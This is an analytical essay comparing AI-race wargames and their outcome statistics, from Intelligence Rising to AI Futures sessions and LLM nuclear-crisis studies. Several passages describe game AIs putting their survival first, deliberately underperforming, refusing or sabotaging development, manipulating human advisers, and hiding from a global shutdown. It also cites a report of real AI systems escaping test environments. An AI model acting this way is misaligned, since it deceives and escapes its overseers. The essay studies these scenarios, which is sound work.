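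The speed and force of the attack shocked the Alphabet player, who noted that neither government had done anything about capability research by companies outside the treaty. Gruetzemacher described conventional strikes on Alphabet's headquarters in Mountain View, while the US player remembered an invasion of Silicon Valley. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of AI talent, which probably meant it could roll only one die for AGI, and the roll failed.

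The US team also tried to surrender, offering to submit to Chinese rule in the hope that this would keep the world from disaster. Gruetzemacher gave the plan a low chance because the country had a populist president, and the dice roll failed. In his account, Congress failed to pass a bill to join a Chinese-led coalition for peaceful AI. The US player remembered that the surrender failed first and the team then decided to defend Alphabet while it rolled for AGI. Gruetzemacher mentions Alphabet's failed roll before the vote in Congress, so the order is uncertain.

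Cotton then ordered a strategic nuclear attack, larger than the Chinese one, to weaken China's technology companies and cyber forces. Only Gruetzemacher mentions nuclear weapons. The US player may have been referring to this attack when describing the defence of Alphabet, but the players don't explain who on the US team chose it or what other options the team discussed.

### The final roll

The nuclear attack failed to stop China. Gruetzemacher decided that the Chinese-led coalition's cyber power was too widely distributed to destroy, and the coalition gained a decisive advantage. His account includes no Chinese nuclear retaliation. Since play continued, he evidently did not treat the attack as reducing global stability to zero.

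China could now proceed carefully. It chose CAIS and spent years validating the safety procedures. Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether the system was safe, and it was. China used it to establish global communist rule, while the United States was close to collapse.

Gruetzemacher later doubted, in particular, that a company in Alphabet's position would openly admit to breaking an agreement led by its own government. He thought it would have pursued AGI in secret. The move had surprised him, so he had not rolled dice to determine whether the project could stay hidden. If it had stayed hidden, China might not have attacked in time.

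The China player had other doubts about the game's realism. Real governments would be much less certain that Alphabet was building an AGI that would take over the world. The game also left out the worldwide recession that the collapse of the American economy would cause, and how the collapse would make political cooperation harder elsewhere. A few players had an unrealistic amount of influence and knew too clearly what their actions would do. Only one person played China, so nobody on the team could object to the attack.

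### Choices that might have changed the ending

A treaty that covered more companies would have removed one of Alphabet's reasons for breaking it. The teams tried to persuade the other companies only after drafting an agreement without them. Gruetzemacher could have let the governments bring those companies into the negotiations from the start. Even then, China's approaching cyber victory would have given the US team a reason to cheat.

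Stronger monitoring would have needed to cover cyber power as well as AI research. If inspectors had found China's build-up early, the other teams would have had several turns to respond. The inspectors would also have needed to be independent of both governments, because the United States was responsible for policing Alphabet and chose to permit the breach. An outside arbiter could have publicly allowed a limited exception for cyber defence and checked that Alphabet didn't use it to pursue AGI.

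The shared victory condition that the US player wanted might have kept the US team in the agreement, since the team had preferred cooperation until China came close to winning. It is less clear that this condition would have changed China's behaviour, because the China player enjoyed competing and had planned from the start to exploit the others' goodwill. A shared victory condition would therefore probably have worked only if it replaced the individual ones.

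More time might have made the biggest difference. The US player remembered the agreement collapsing within about ten minutes, but a turn represents two years, in which a real government could send officials to Alphabet, call Beijing or go to court. If Gruetzemacher had paused the game after Alphabet announced its research and allowed each team one emergency action, the US team could have tried to halt the project before China attacked. He could also have required China to issue an ultimatum first, which would have given Alphabet a chance to back down.

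## Exercises played under other rules

In Intelligence Rising, nobody plays the AI. Teams decide whether to deploy it, and a dice roll then determines whether it was safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs exercises in which a participant plays the AI systems. That participant can bargain with governments, refuse to work or mislead everyone else, so players in human roles can lose even if they avoid a war.

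### A person playing the AI

Many of the games follow *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo described to the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 as the group's best guess at how events would unfold month by month. In the scenario, companies automate AI research in 2027, and progress then becomes extremely fast. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes a session with about a dozen people around a conference table. They played roles such as the US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on. Players pursued their characters' goals, and a facilitator from the group guided the game.

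Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice for its values, which produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. In some sessions the player draws the AI's goals from a wider set that includes aligned goals (those that match what people want), misaligned goals (those that don't), and mixtures of the two.

In Intelligence Rising, the safety check comes after deployment, so its result can't influence earlier turns. In the AI Futures games, dice determine the AI's goals at the start, and the other players may have to infer them from what the AI does. They can mistake an aligned AI for a misaligned one, or the reverse. In one session the Western AI was aligned, but whenever its own side tried to draw out its abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified the other Western players. After the game, the AI's player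 explained that the AI did this to ensure a smooth transition.

An AI player can also slow the race. In one game, misaligned AIs refused to build more powerful successors because they didn't think they could control them. In another, an American AI stopped helping to develop more advanced AI until people it trusted took charge of the companies, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. A participant in a similar game doubted its realism because the AIs had started with an optimistic mix of values.

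Adler points out that a real superintelligence, meaning an AI better than the best humans at everything, would probably make better plans than he did. The games may therefore understate what a hostile AI could do. They may also overstate it, because the organisers have to assume how persuasive or skilled the AI is at each stage, and players' results depend heavily on those assumptions.

### Trusting the AI, or unplugging it

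*AI #92*, a weekly newsletter, reports on a game at a conference called The Curve in November 2024. Its writer played Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, until a die roll settled a power struggle over a merged American AI project, and then had to play Elon Musk. At one point OpenAI took its worries about alignment to the president, who was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond.

The game ended well, but the newsletter attributes this to a lucky roll that gave the AIs almost ideal values. Players agreed to a pause near the end, but it wasn't strict enough to work, and misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. By then everyone was handing decisions to the AIs. The AIs didn't need to manipulate anyone, only to seem helpful, because players who refused to delegate expected to lose to those who did. Teams in Intelligence Rising deploy risky systems for much the same reason,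 so this pressure doesn't depend on Intelligence Rising's formal victory conditions.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* in which an AI openly turned against its makers and countries then cooperated to unplug all the servers. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped to fight it. At the end, they largely agreed that it would find a way to regain power and that humanity had lost.

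This result rests on the players' judgement about what would have happened next, since the game stopped before the hidden AI did anything decisive. The game still raised a problem that Intelligence Rising can't represent well. In Intelligence Rising, preventing an unsafe deployment is enough to prevent the disaster, whereas in the Washington game the countries needed to have a fast shutdown ready before they knew they needed one.

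The organisers don't appear to have published a tally of how their games end. The nearest thing is the description of Win-Win's interview with Kokotajlo, *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, which says that "so many of them end with one person taking over the world", though this is the podcast hosts' wording and they give no count. It does suggest a concern about one person seizing power, which the four-team format of Intelligence Rising may hide because a team there wins or loses as a unit and nobody asks which of its members ends up in charge.

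### A pause led by Washington and a pause led by Beijing

One participant played in two AI Futures sessions in which one government was unusually competent and very worried about AI. In one session, the American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The players representing the AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

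The American session resembled Plan A, the policy in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict it, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government does what his group advises. The easy win is therefore evidence that a determined American government could make a pause work in the game, but not that a government is likely to try.

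The difference in bargaining power comes from what each country can expect if talks fail. The United States has more computing power and international influence. Without a deal, it will probably win the race, at some risk that AI takes over. China will probably lose the race, so it is happy to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the American-led session, it couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

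Suppose American leaders value full control of the future at 1. They think racing gives them a probability *p* of getting there safely, and that AI built after a pause would be safe with probability *s*. If they give China a share *x* in return for its cooperation, a pause is worth *s*(1 − *x*) to them. They prefer it to racing when

*x* < 1 − *p*/*s*.

If the Americans think *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.9, they can give away up to 44% and still come out ahead. If they see no danger in racing and put both at 0.9, they won't give away anything. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why China's worry didn't help it. The condition doesn't include China's own estimate of the danger. Being worried makes China want the deal more, but gives it nothing extra to offer an American government that isn't worried.

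In the Optimal China session, China put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power and could be ahead in safety, but neither gave it enough leverage. Kokotajlo agreed that its position was difficult but thought its players could have been bolder by pushing harder for a deal early. Under the condition above, China would have to lower *p*, either by convincing American leaders that racing is dangerous or by making them less likely to win. If pressure cut *p* from 0.9 to 0.6, the United States could concede up to a third without losing out. But pressure that strong might include sabotage or threats of force, which could start the war that the deal was supposed to prevent. China also had very little time, because the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence, less than half of one turn in Intelligence Rising.

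### How the AIs won against Optimal China

The AIs in that session wanted power but accepted some ethical limits on how to get it. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for flagrant misconduct, which these AIs would have avoided anyway. The AIs were very persuasive before they were superhuman in other ways. Once everyone important relied on AI advisers, the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own aims. They could also get their own values written into the rules for AI behaviour by influencing the people who wrote those rules.

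Copies of an AI with different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) often came into conflict. During a power struggle at an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. Even so, the five largest AI factions held something like 90% of the computing power, and the AIs in OpenAI's data centres grew from about 20% of the world's AI population to a little over 50% at one point.

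Non-nuclear missile strikes also destroyed data centres, which removed much of the world's computing power and made Taiwan's chip production far more important. For example, if the world's existing chips equal 24 months of Taiwanese production, one month's output adds about 4%. If strikes destroy three-quarters of those chips, a month's output adds about 17%. A blockade of Taiwan in Intelligence Rising does less damage because companies keep the chips they already have.

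### Animal advocates in a great-power race

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a version of the AI 2027 game in Warsaw. The organiser, Sentient Futures, wanted to find out whether advocates' current strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Participants represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media, with roles matched to their expertise. They played four rounds in three hours.

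The game began in January 2029, with JD Vance's administration in office in the US and China exporting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens to parts of Africa. Advocates campaigned against the system there, but consumers cared more about cheap and reliable food. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, removing one of the movement's main hopes in the country. It also blocked imports of the Chinese farming system, which prompted American meat companies to build their own.

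Advocates organised a strike by vegan staff at an AI company, which worked briefly. After the second round, the facilitators announced that American companies had developed AGI. Once AGI could replace the vegan staff, the government ordered the company to fire them. The government also revoked the tax-exempt status of some groups and foundations, partly because of pressure from meat industry lobbyists. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president.

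Great-power rivalry didn't hurt every plan. Several governments invested in alternative proteins because they feared wartime food shortages, and AI company staff who had grown rich donated hundreds of millions of dollars to the movement. But these gains depended on decisions the advocates didn't control.

Meanwhile the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China increased its own production and made a deal with the European Union for components. An agreement to pause AI soon collapsed. By the last round China was stockpiling food, and the organisers thought a world war was close, though none had begun. They reported that all their runs ended in escalation between the United States and China.

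This result is striking for a game about animals, but the runs were not independent tests, because they used rules adapted from the same exercise and shared its assumptions about rapid AI progress. The organisers called their starting forecast amateur and said that next time they would make players spend more actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

### Forty players with few limits

The Endgame, by D. Scott Phoenix, gives players much more freedom. About 40 people tested it in Berkeley over three rounds, in roles that included AI companies, investors, the public and a three-person team for the AI. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, the game had no resource system. Players could declare actions, such as a company releasing a new model or China launching a cyber attack, and the game master decided what happened. The United States and China went to war early, and the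 public tried to launch a coup against the American government. Players weren't sure whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or criminals using a powerful model.

An early war is unsurprising when players can start one without drawing on a budget. The Endgame also had only two states, because the designer had dropped the European Union after its players found little to do. *Megagame Design* suggests that having only two states may presuppose conflict between them, and prefers a small group of powers whose alliances can change. The same criticism applies to Intelligence Rising.

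One commenter thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame as from more than six hours of an AI Futures game. They were frustrated that both games depended on quick decisions by the game master. The free-form games that preceded Intelligence Rising had a similar weakness, and CSER says that fixed rules later made play more consistent.

### Advisers who don't know whom to blame

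RAND, an American research organisation, designed an exercise with only one government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise's Robot Insurgency scenario, which began in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council who had to recommend a response to the president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants across the four groups, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. Each two-hour run had two turns.

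In the first turn, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are happening around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

The advisers' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed.

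- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread.

Participants couldn't prepare to confront China and work closely with it at the same time. Some measures made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks made participants favour more aggressive responses, so a government might act against the wrong enemy before it had identified the attacker.

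In the second turn, participants in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and Smith and colleagues list a back channel to Beijing among the capabilities they wanted to have in advance. This fits the finding from early role-play games that a common threat helps players cooperate, but players first have to recognise that the threat is common. A rogue AI might delay this recognition by making its attack look Chinese.

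The scenario has become less remote since 2025. In the August 2026 Lawfare interview, the host cited AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken out of their testing environments and hacked outside organisations without their developers intending it.

RAND's runs can't show how often such a crisis leads to war. No one played China, so no one could deny responsibility, retaliate or reject an offer of help. The participants only made recommendations, and the news in the second turn was written in advance, so their advice in the first turn didn't affect it.

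### Comparing the designs

| Exercise | Players | Starting point | Victory rule | Adjudication | Conflict observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8 to 12, as two governments and two companies | Several years before RTAI | Safe RTAI, or a large lead in budget or power | Facilitator, scores and dice | Frequent hacking; runners-up attack "in quite a few games" |
| AI Futures, US-led pause | Governments, companies and others, with a player for the AIs | Worried, competent US government | Characters' own goals | Facilitator, with dice or a draw for the AIs' goals | None reported; pause succeeds |
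| AI Futures, Optimal China | Similar roles | Worried, competent Chinese government, about nine months before superintelligence | Characters' own goals | As above | Missile strikes on data centres; AIs win |
| Warsaw | 19 animal-movement leaders, in roles from governments to advocates | January 2029, with AGI after the second round | Characters' own goals | Facilitators, with adapted AI 2027 rules | Failed pause and preparations for war |
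| The Endgame | About 40, with three as the AI | Today's AI industry | Characters' own goals | Game master's discretion, no resource limits | Early US–China war and an attempted coup |
| Robot Insurgency | 11 to 14 a run, all as US advisers | Cyber attack by an unknown party | None | Prepared scenario in two turns | None possible; advisers consider force against China |

Almost every row differs from the others in several ways, so few of the differences in outcome can be traced to a single cause. The two AI Futures sessions come closest to a controlled comparison, but the AIs' goals could vary between them, as well as which government wanted a pause. A luckier draw of goals might have saved Optimal China, and a worse one might have made the American pause harder to keep. The bargaining argument explains why China failed to get a deal, but it doesn't show that this failure alone let the AIs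 win.

The AI player also may not be the only reason for the AI takeovers in these games. The AI Futures exercises start closer to superintelligence than Intelligence Rising does, assume faster progress and allow the AI to be extremely persuasive. Any of these could produce more takeovers even if a dice roll replaced the player.

RAND's advisers were keen to cooperate with China in the second turn, but they played against no rival, had nothing to win and faced an enemy that threatened both countries. Many of them also had government experience. Removing the victory conditions from Intelligence Rising would reproduce only one of these circumstances, and Warsaw and The Endgame suggest that it wouldn't be enough to prevent escalation.

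The AI Futures Project could separate some of these causes with fairly little effort by running the same scenario several times, holding the AI's goals constant and changing only which government wants a pause. It could then repeat the scenario with an earlier start to see whether more time gives China the leverage it lacked.

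## How players and the roles they take change the outcome

Games with the same rules can end very differently when different people play them. Players bring their own knowledge and worries, and their roles come with resources, constraints and a reputation. If a China team funds safety research, an observer can't tell from that move alone whether the players care about safety themselves, the rules make the research attractive to any team in that position, or the players believe the real Chinese government would fund it.

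### Technical, policy and business backgrounds

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say players with technical AI backgrounds often focused more on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to emphasise governance or markets. They don't report whether technical players raced harder or policy players signed more treaties. At a guess, a team of engineers playing the American government might spend its policy actions on chips and talent and leave regulation until too late.

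Measuring such effects would take many games. If runners-up attacked in 50% of games among technical players and 30% of games among policy players, facilitators would need roughly 90 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. The record covers only 43 games, and players' backgrounds varied within games as well as between them.

Some organisers also match people to roles, as those of the Warsaw game about animal advocacy did. This probably makes the portrayals more accurate, but it makes the effects of the person and the role impossible to separate. If everyone playing a company leader comes from business, nobody can tell whether a reckless decision came from the player's background or from the company's position in a race.

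### Concern about AI risk and experience of the game

The players of Intelligence Rising knew far more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and in another 14, at least a couple of players belonged to one of these groups. The five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and are often very interested in AI risk. At most four games had no players from either group, so there is almost no comparison group.

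Knowledge seems to change what players discuss. In the first couple of turns, especially in games played before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, players tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and usually turned to catastrophic risks later. As participants became better informed over the years, they focused more on races and the difficulty of coordination. Even so, no team delayed a finished RTAI system over imminent safety concerns.

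The finding that almost every game had a safety champion depends heavily on who was playing. Suppose each player independently has some chance of championing safety out of personal conviction. In a game with ten players, the chance of at least one champion is then:

| Chance that a given player champions safety | Chance of at least one champion |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
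| 30% | 97% |

On these illustrative numbers, a group in which only a quarter of the players care strongly about safety would produce a champion in almost every game, while a group of defence officials or investors might not. Some teams began championing safety midway through a game, perhaps as the danger became clearer to them, so personal conviction isn't the whole explanation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a champion often helped steer the game towards safer deployment but couldn't guarantee a good ending.

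They report no separate effect of having played before. A player who has seen a game end in war might start negotiating earlier, but one who knows the victory conditions might exploit them, as the experienced China player did with a secret cyber build-up.

### Why companies seem less responsible than governments

The facilitators' impression that companies are less responsible than either government is better evidence that roles affect how people play, because the same sort of people play all the teams. This evidence would be even stronger if facilitators assigned teams at random, since people who enjoy competing might otherwise choose to play companies.

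The rules probably account for much of the pattern, since safety work slows a company's progress in the race. Players may also act recklessly when playing technology companies because they expect such companies to behave that way. Four of the 43 games were for AI companies. Comparing those games with the others could have shown how people inside the industry portray it, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't make that comparison.

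Players' expectations also limit which endings they will accept. Players often objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to control what happened next. The facilitators think this objection may be realistic, but they also suspect a lack of imagination, citing the East India Company's power in the 1700s as a precedent. Players seem to find a reckless company more believable than an all-powerful one, which may partly explain why the recurring stories end in conflicts between states.

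### A steady China and a distracted United States

China teams assign AI talent to safety research, or have Tencent do so, and bring up safety with American companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe China as typically more responsible and predictable than the United States. When China wins, the players have often reduced the safety risks as far as they can. But China teams also attack rivals that are about to deploy.

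The rules make this contrast more likely, because only the American team faces elections and almost anyone would look steadier in China's position. To find out how much the players' beliefs add, facilitators could run some games in which China has a leadership crisis and the United States has no elections, or in which the countries are called State A and State B. If teams labelled "China" were still more careful under the American rules, the players' image of China would be a likely cause. That image would matter less if the more careful team was whichever one had the easier rules.

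Few players had direct experience of either government. Of the 35 games with a listed location, 21 were in the UK, 7 in the United States, 6 elsewhere in Europe, 1 in Singapore and none in China. Many of the people playing American presidents were probably not American. The facilitators also doubt that players' greater ease with Western roles makes those portrayals more accurate. A British student who follows American news may confidently play a Republican president and still get the president's treaty policy wrong, or may portray a Democratic president too generously.

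Players may fill the gaps in an unfamiliar role with their own views. Someone who worries about AI and knows little about the Chinese government could easily play a Chinese leader who worries about AI. China would then act cautiously in the game even if no player had a favourable opinion of its government.

### Why a portrayal of China is not evidence about China

A player's portrayal of China is evidence about the Chinese government only if the portrayal would probably have been different under a different government. Suppose Western players know little about the government's intentions, so they portray a careful China 70% of the time if the real government is careful and 65% of the time if it isn't. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the government is careful should be about 52% confident after seeing one careful portrayal.

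Running more games adds little evidence, because the players have read the same news and share many assumptions. If the observer saw 43 careful portrayals and wrongly treated them as independent, their confidence would rise to 96%, but nearly all of that increase would come from counting the same Western beliefs repeatedly.

A specialist in Chinese politics could portray China better, but the evidence would then come from the specialist's knowledge, which an interviewer could also ask about directly. Chinese officials would know more, but they might have reasons to hide how their government would act, and they are hard to recruit. In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, note that organisers already struggle to get an American general for a day, and that people connected to the Chinese or Russian governments are even harder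 to recruit.

A game about Taiwan at George Mason University in December 2023 shows how much the outcome can depend on the people playing China. A human team and an AI system each acted as the US National Security Council, while National Security Institute staff played China and responded to each separately, according to the institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). The institute's announcement, *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024), describes the human team as consistently more aggressive than the AI. The staff had China invade Taiwan in the final turn against the cautious AI but back down against the humans.

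The players who backed down as China worked for an American institute, and they may have backed down because they already believed in deterrence. The game therefore shows what they thought would deter China, but not whether firmness would actually do so.

### Human experts and language models in a Taiwan crisis

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of the player from those of the role better than game records can. Two studies with language models are relevant, although neither simulates a race to transformative AI.

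Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 107 national security experts play through a US–China crisis in 21 teams. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president after Chinese militia boats harassed a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, they set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew was trained. By the second move, the weapon had killed members of the Chinese militia, and the teams had to respond to a China that sought either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

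China's attitude affected what the human teams did, while the crew's training had no detectable effect and the weapon's accuracy had no clear effect. So in games where people play China, a player's guess about Beijing also influences the American players, whose reactions shape the rest of the game.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate whole teams, including the discussion among six players. Each model played 80 games. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often. The differences for the other actions were statistically significant. The models were more likely than the humans to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. GPT-3.5 tended to be more violent than GPT-4.

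Changing the simulated players' professions, ages or genders made no significant difference to the models' decisions, and neither did describing everyone on a team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". Instructions attached to the role did have an effect. When the briefing included the president's priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels 0.17 more times per game, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. The top priority was to protect American service members, which may have prompted the model to shoot first.

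This 2024 result comes from simulated players run on models that newer ones have long since replaced, so it doesn't show that a human player's background is unimportant. It does mean that researchers couldn't use those models to find out how pacifists or generals would play. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, so they would have been poor substitutes for a real team in which one person might object to an attack.

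### The same crisis with different players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once.

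At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a move that was already extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

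Three matches that used the same scenario, about the credibility of an alliance, offer the most useful comparison for role-play games. Payne scored each action on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is tactical use, 850 is a strategic threat and 1,000 is full strategic war.

| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
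| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns |

With the same states and rules, one pair of players approached all-out nuclear war and another never fired a nuclear weapon. Each pair played only one game, so chance could explain some of the difference. Payne also had the models play both states over the tournament and found that their typical behaviour stayed the same on either side, which suggests that the player mattered more than the role.

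The role still affected the reasoning. One of the two leaders was described as "unpredictable", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Payne presents Gemini as a player that cultivates unpredictability, but some of the reasoning he quotes repeats those words from its role description. Human players given a short description of a foreign leader may do something similar, and an observer could then mistake the designer's description for the player's own judgement.

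The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. No humans played under these rules, so the 95% figure can't show whether the models were more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne says the earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than human experts, but its results were more mixed. In the George Mason game, the humans were the aggressive ones.

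A player's behaviour can also change with the time available. In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost all four of its games against other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. The change still resembles the endgame of Intelligence Rising, in which teams that have avoided military force for most of the game launch attacks when they are about to lose. Facilitators could test whether the approaching end causes these attacks by not telling players which turn is the last.

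## How much the reported frequencies can show

Phrases such as "in quite a few games" are the facilitators' later judgements of how often something happened in Intelligence Rising. They published no counts for most outcomes.

### How the facilitators compiled their findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues worked from written notes on some of the games and from memory for the rest. They encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, with space for the date, the type of group, any changes to the format, and what happened in the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators also ranked how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements, military threats, cyber operations and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games (40%), and the study doesn't include the rankings. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a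 report for the client.

Alexander Saeri, the co-author who had not run any games, then helped the three facilitators choose their research questions. They asked what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours had recurred, and how running the games had changed their views. Saeri gave the facilitators the forms from the games they had each run, and each wrote his answers alone. In a joint session, they put these answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into groups, named the groups and added observations as they talked.

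This is a sensible way to collect expert impressions. The three facilitators wrote their lists separately, so the most confident one couldn't steer the others from the start. But the method is poorly suited to estimating frequencies. A facilitator asked about recurring behaviour will think of games in which the runner-up attacked, and has little reason to list the games in which it could have attacked and didn't. Dramatic endings are also easier to remember.

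The facilitators had a lot to remember, since they submitted the study in September 2024, two months after the last game and four years after the first. They list more than one facilitator for only 10 of the 43 games. At least 16 games therefore had neither a completed form nor a second facilitator who could correct the first one's memory, although client reports may cover some of these.

### Where bias could enter

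The same three people designed the game, ruled on what happened in it and wrote up the results. They acknowledge that they push the stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". A facilitator who has seen several runners-up attack may find attacks more plausible, and may then rule in the attackers' favour or mention military options to players. Later games would then seem to confirm the earlier ones, even with different players.

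The three facilitators regularly compared notes and made small changes to the rules as a result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that this makes their reflections less independent. The facilitators are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. When all three agree that races are destabilising, their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion but much weaker than three independent findings.

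Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, which helps explain why so many players were already interested in AI. The facilitators suggest that other teams run similar games with other kinds of players and in other parts of the world.

Leaving out the games with the policy tree keeps the rules consistent, but if the policy tree helped governments slow the race, the 43 games wouldn't show it. The facilitators don't say how many games they excluded.

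The facilitators' pay is probably a smaller source of bias. They received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, but about half the games were unpaid, and they often volunteered for the others. They may care more about showing that a game they spent years developing is useful.

The study lists the date, facilitators, type of client, location and payment status of all 43 games, so readers can check these details. For the 38 games outside conferences, the main text gives totals of 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which add up to 39. The list shows that 21 of them were paid and that the 22nd paid game was at a conference. This mistake doesn't affect any of the findings, but readers could find it only because the facilitators published the list. A similar list of attacks, treaties and defections would let readers check the more important claims.

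### What exact counts would add

Suppose the 17 forms showed that a runner-up attacked in 6 games. The observed rate would be 35%, but a small sample can easily differ from the rate in a long series of similar games. A 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for that long-run rate. For an observed share *p* in *n* games, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

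where *z* is 1.96. The table applies this to three invented results.

| Hypothetical result | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A party defected in 4 of 5 games with a treaty | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| A runner-up attacked in 6 of the 17 games with a form | 35% | 17% to 59% |
| A runner-up attacked in 15 of all 43 games | 35% | 22% to 50% |

Six attacks in 17 games is consistent with attacks being fairly unusual or happening in more than half of all games. Counting all 43 games would narrow the range, but not enough to tell whether attacks happen in a quarter of games or nearly half. Findings about treaties would be even less certain, because only a few games had an agreement to slow or share the development of RTAI.

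These intervals account only for chance. They would be misleading if facilitators were more likely to fill in the form after an exciting game. In the second example, nothing is known about the other 26 games, so the rate across all 43 could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those 26 had an attack, to 74%, if all of them did.

The finding that no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns is one of the few with an exact number. If a delay has probability *d* in each game, the chance of seeing none in 43 games is (1 − *d*)⁴³. This falls to 5% when *d* is about 7%, so a higher rate of delay would be hard to reconcile with the result. (A two-sided interval, like those in the table, puts the limit at about 8%.)

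But facilitators offered the choice in "almost all" games, so the relevant number of games is somewhat lower than 43. If only 30 games had a team that could deploy and was offered the choice, the 7% limit would rise to about 10%.

The calculation also treats the games as independent. If the outcomes of games run by the same facilitator are slightly correlated (0.1), and each facilitator ran about 14 games, a standard correction divides the 43 games by 1 + 13 × 0.1. This is equivalent to about 19 independent games and gives a limit of about 15%. Delays would still be rare at that limit, so the finding holds fairly well after these corrections.

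The result also depends on what counts as a delay. In the online game that ended in a nuclear attack, which may be one of the 43, the China team spent years validating its system before full deployment. If that counted as a delay, the result would be 1 in 43, and the two-sided upper limit would rise from 8% to 12%. Researchers who publish counts therefore also need to publish their definitions, preferably written before they look at the games.

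### Why more games would not give the odds of a real war

If facilitators ran 1,000 games and runners-up attacked in 350, the interval would shrink to between 32% and 38%. That would be a precise estimate of how often runners-up attack in Intelligence Rising, with its rules, facilitators and usual players, but not of the chance that China or the United States will attack the other over AI.

A small change to the rules could change how often players attempt strikes, without any change in the real China or United States. A die currently counts as a success on a 5 or 6, so an attack with two dice has a 56% chance of at least one success. If only a 6 counted, the chance would be 31%. Strikes would fail more often, and players would probably attempt fewer of them.

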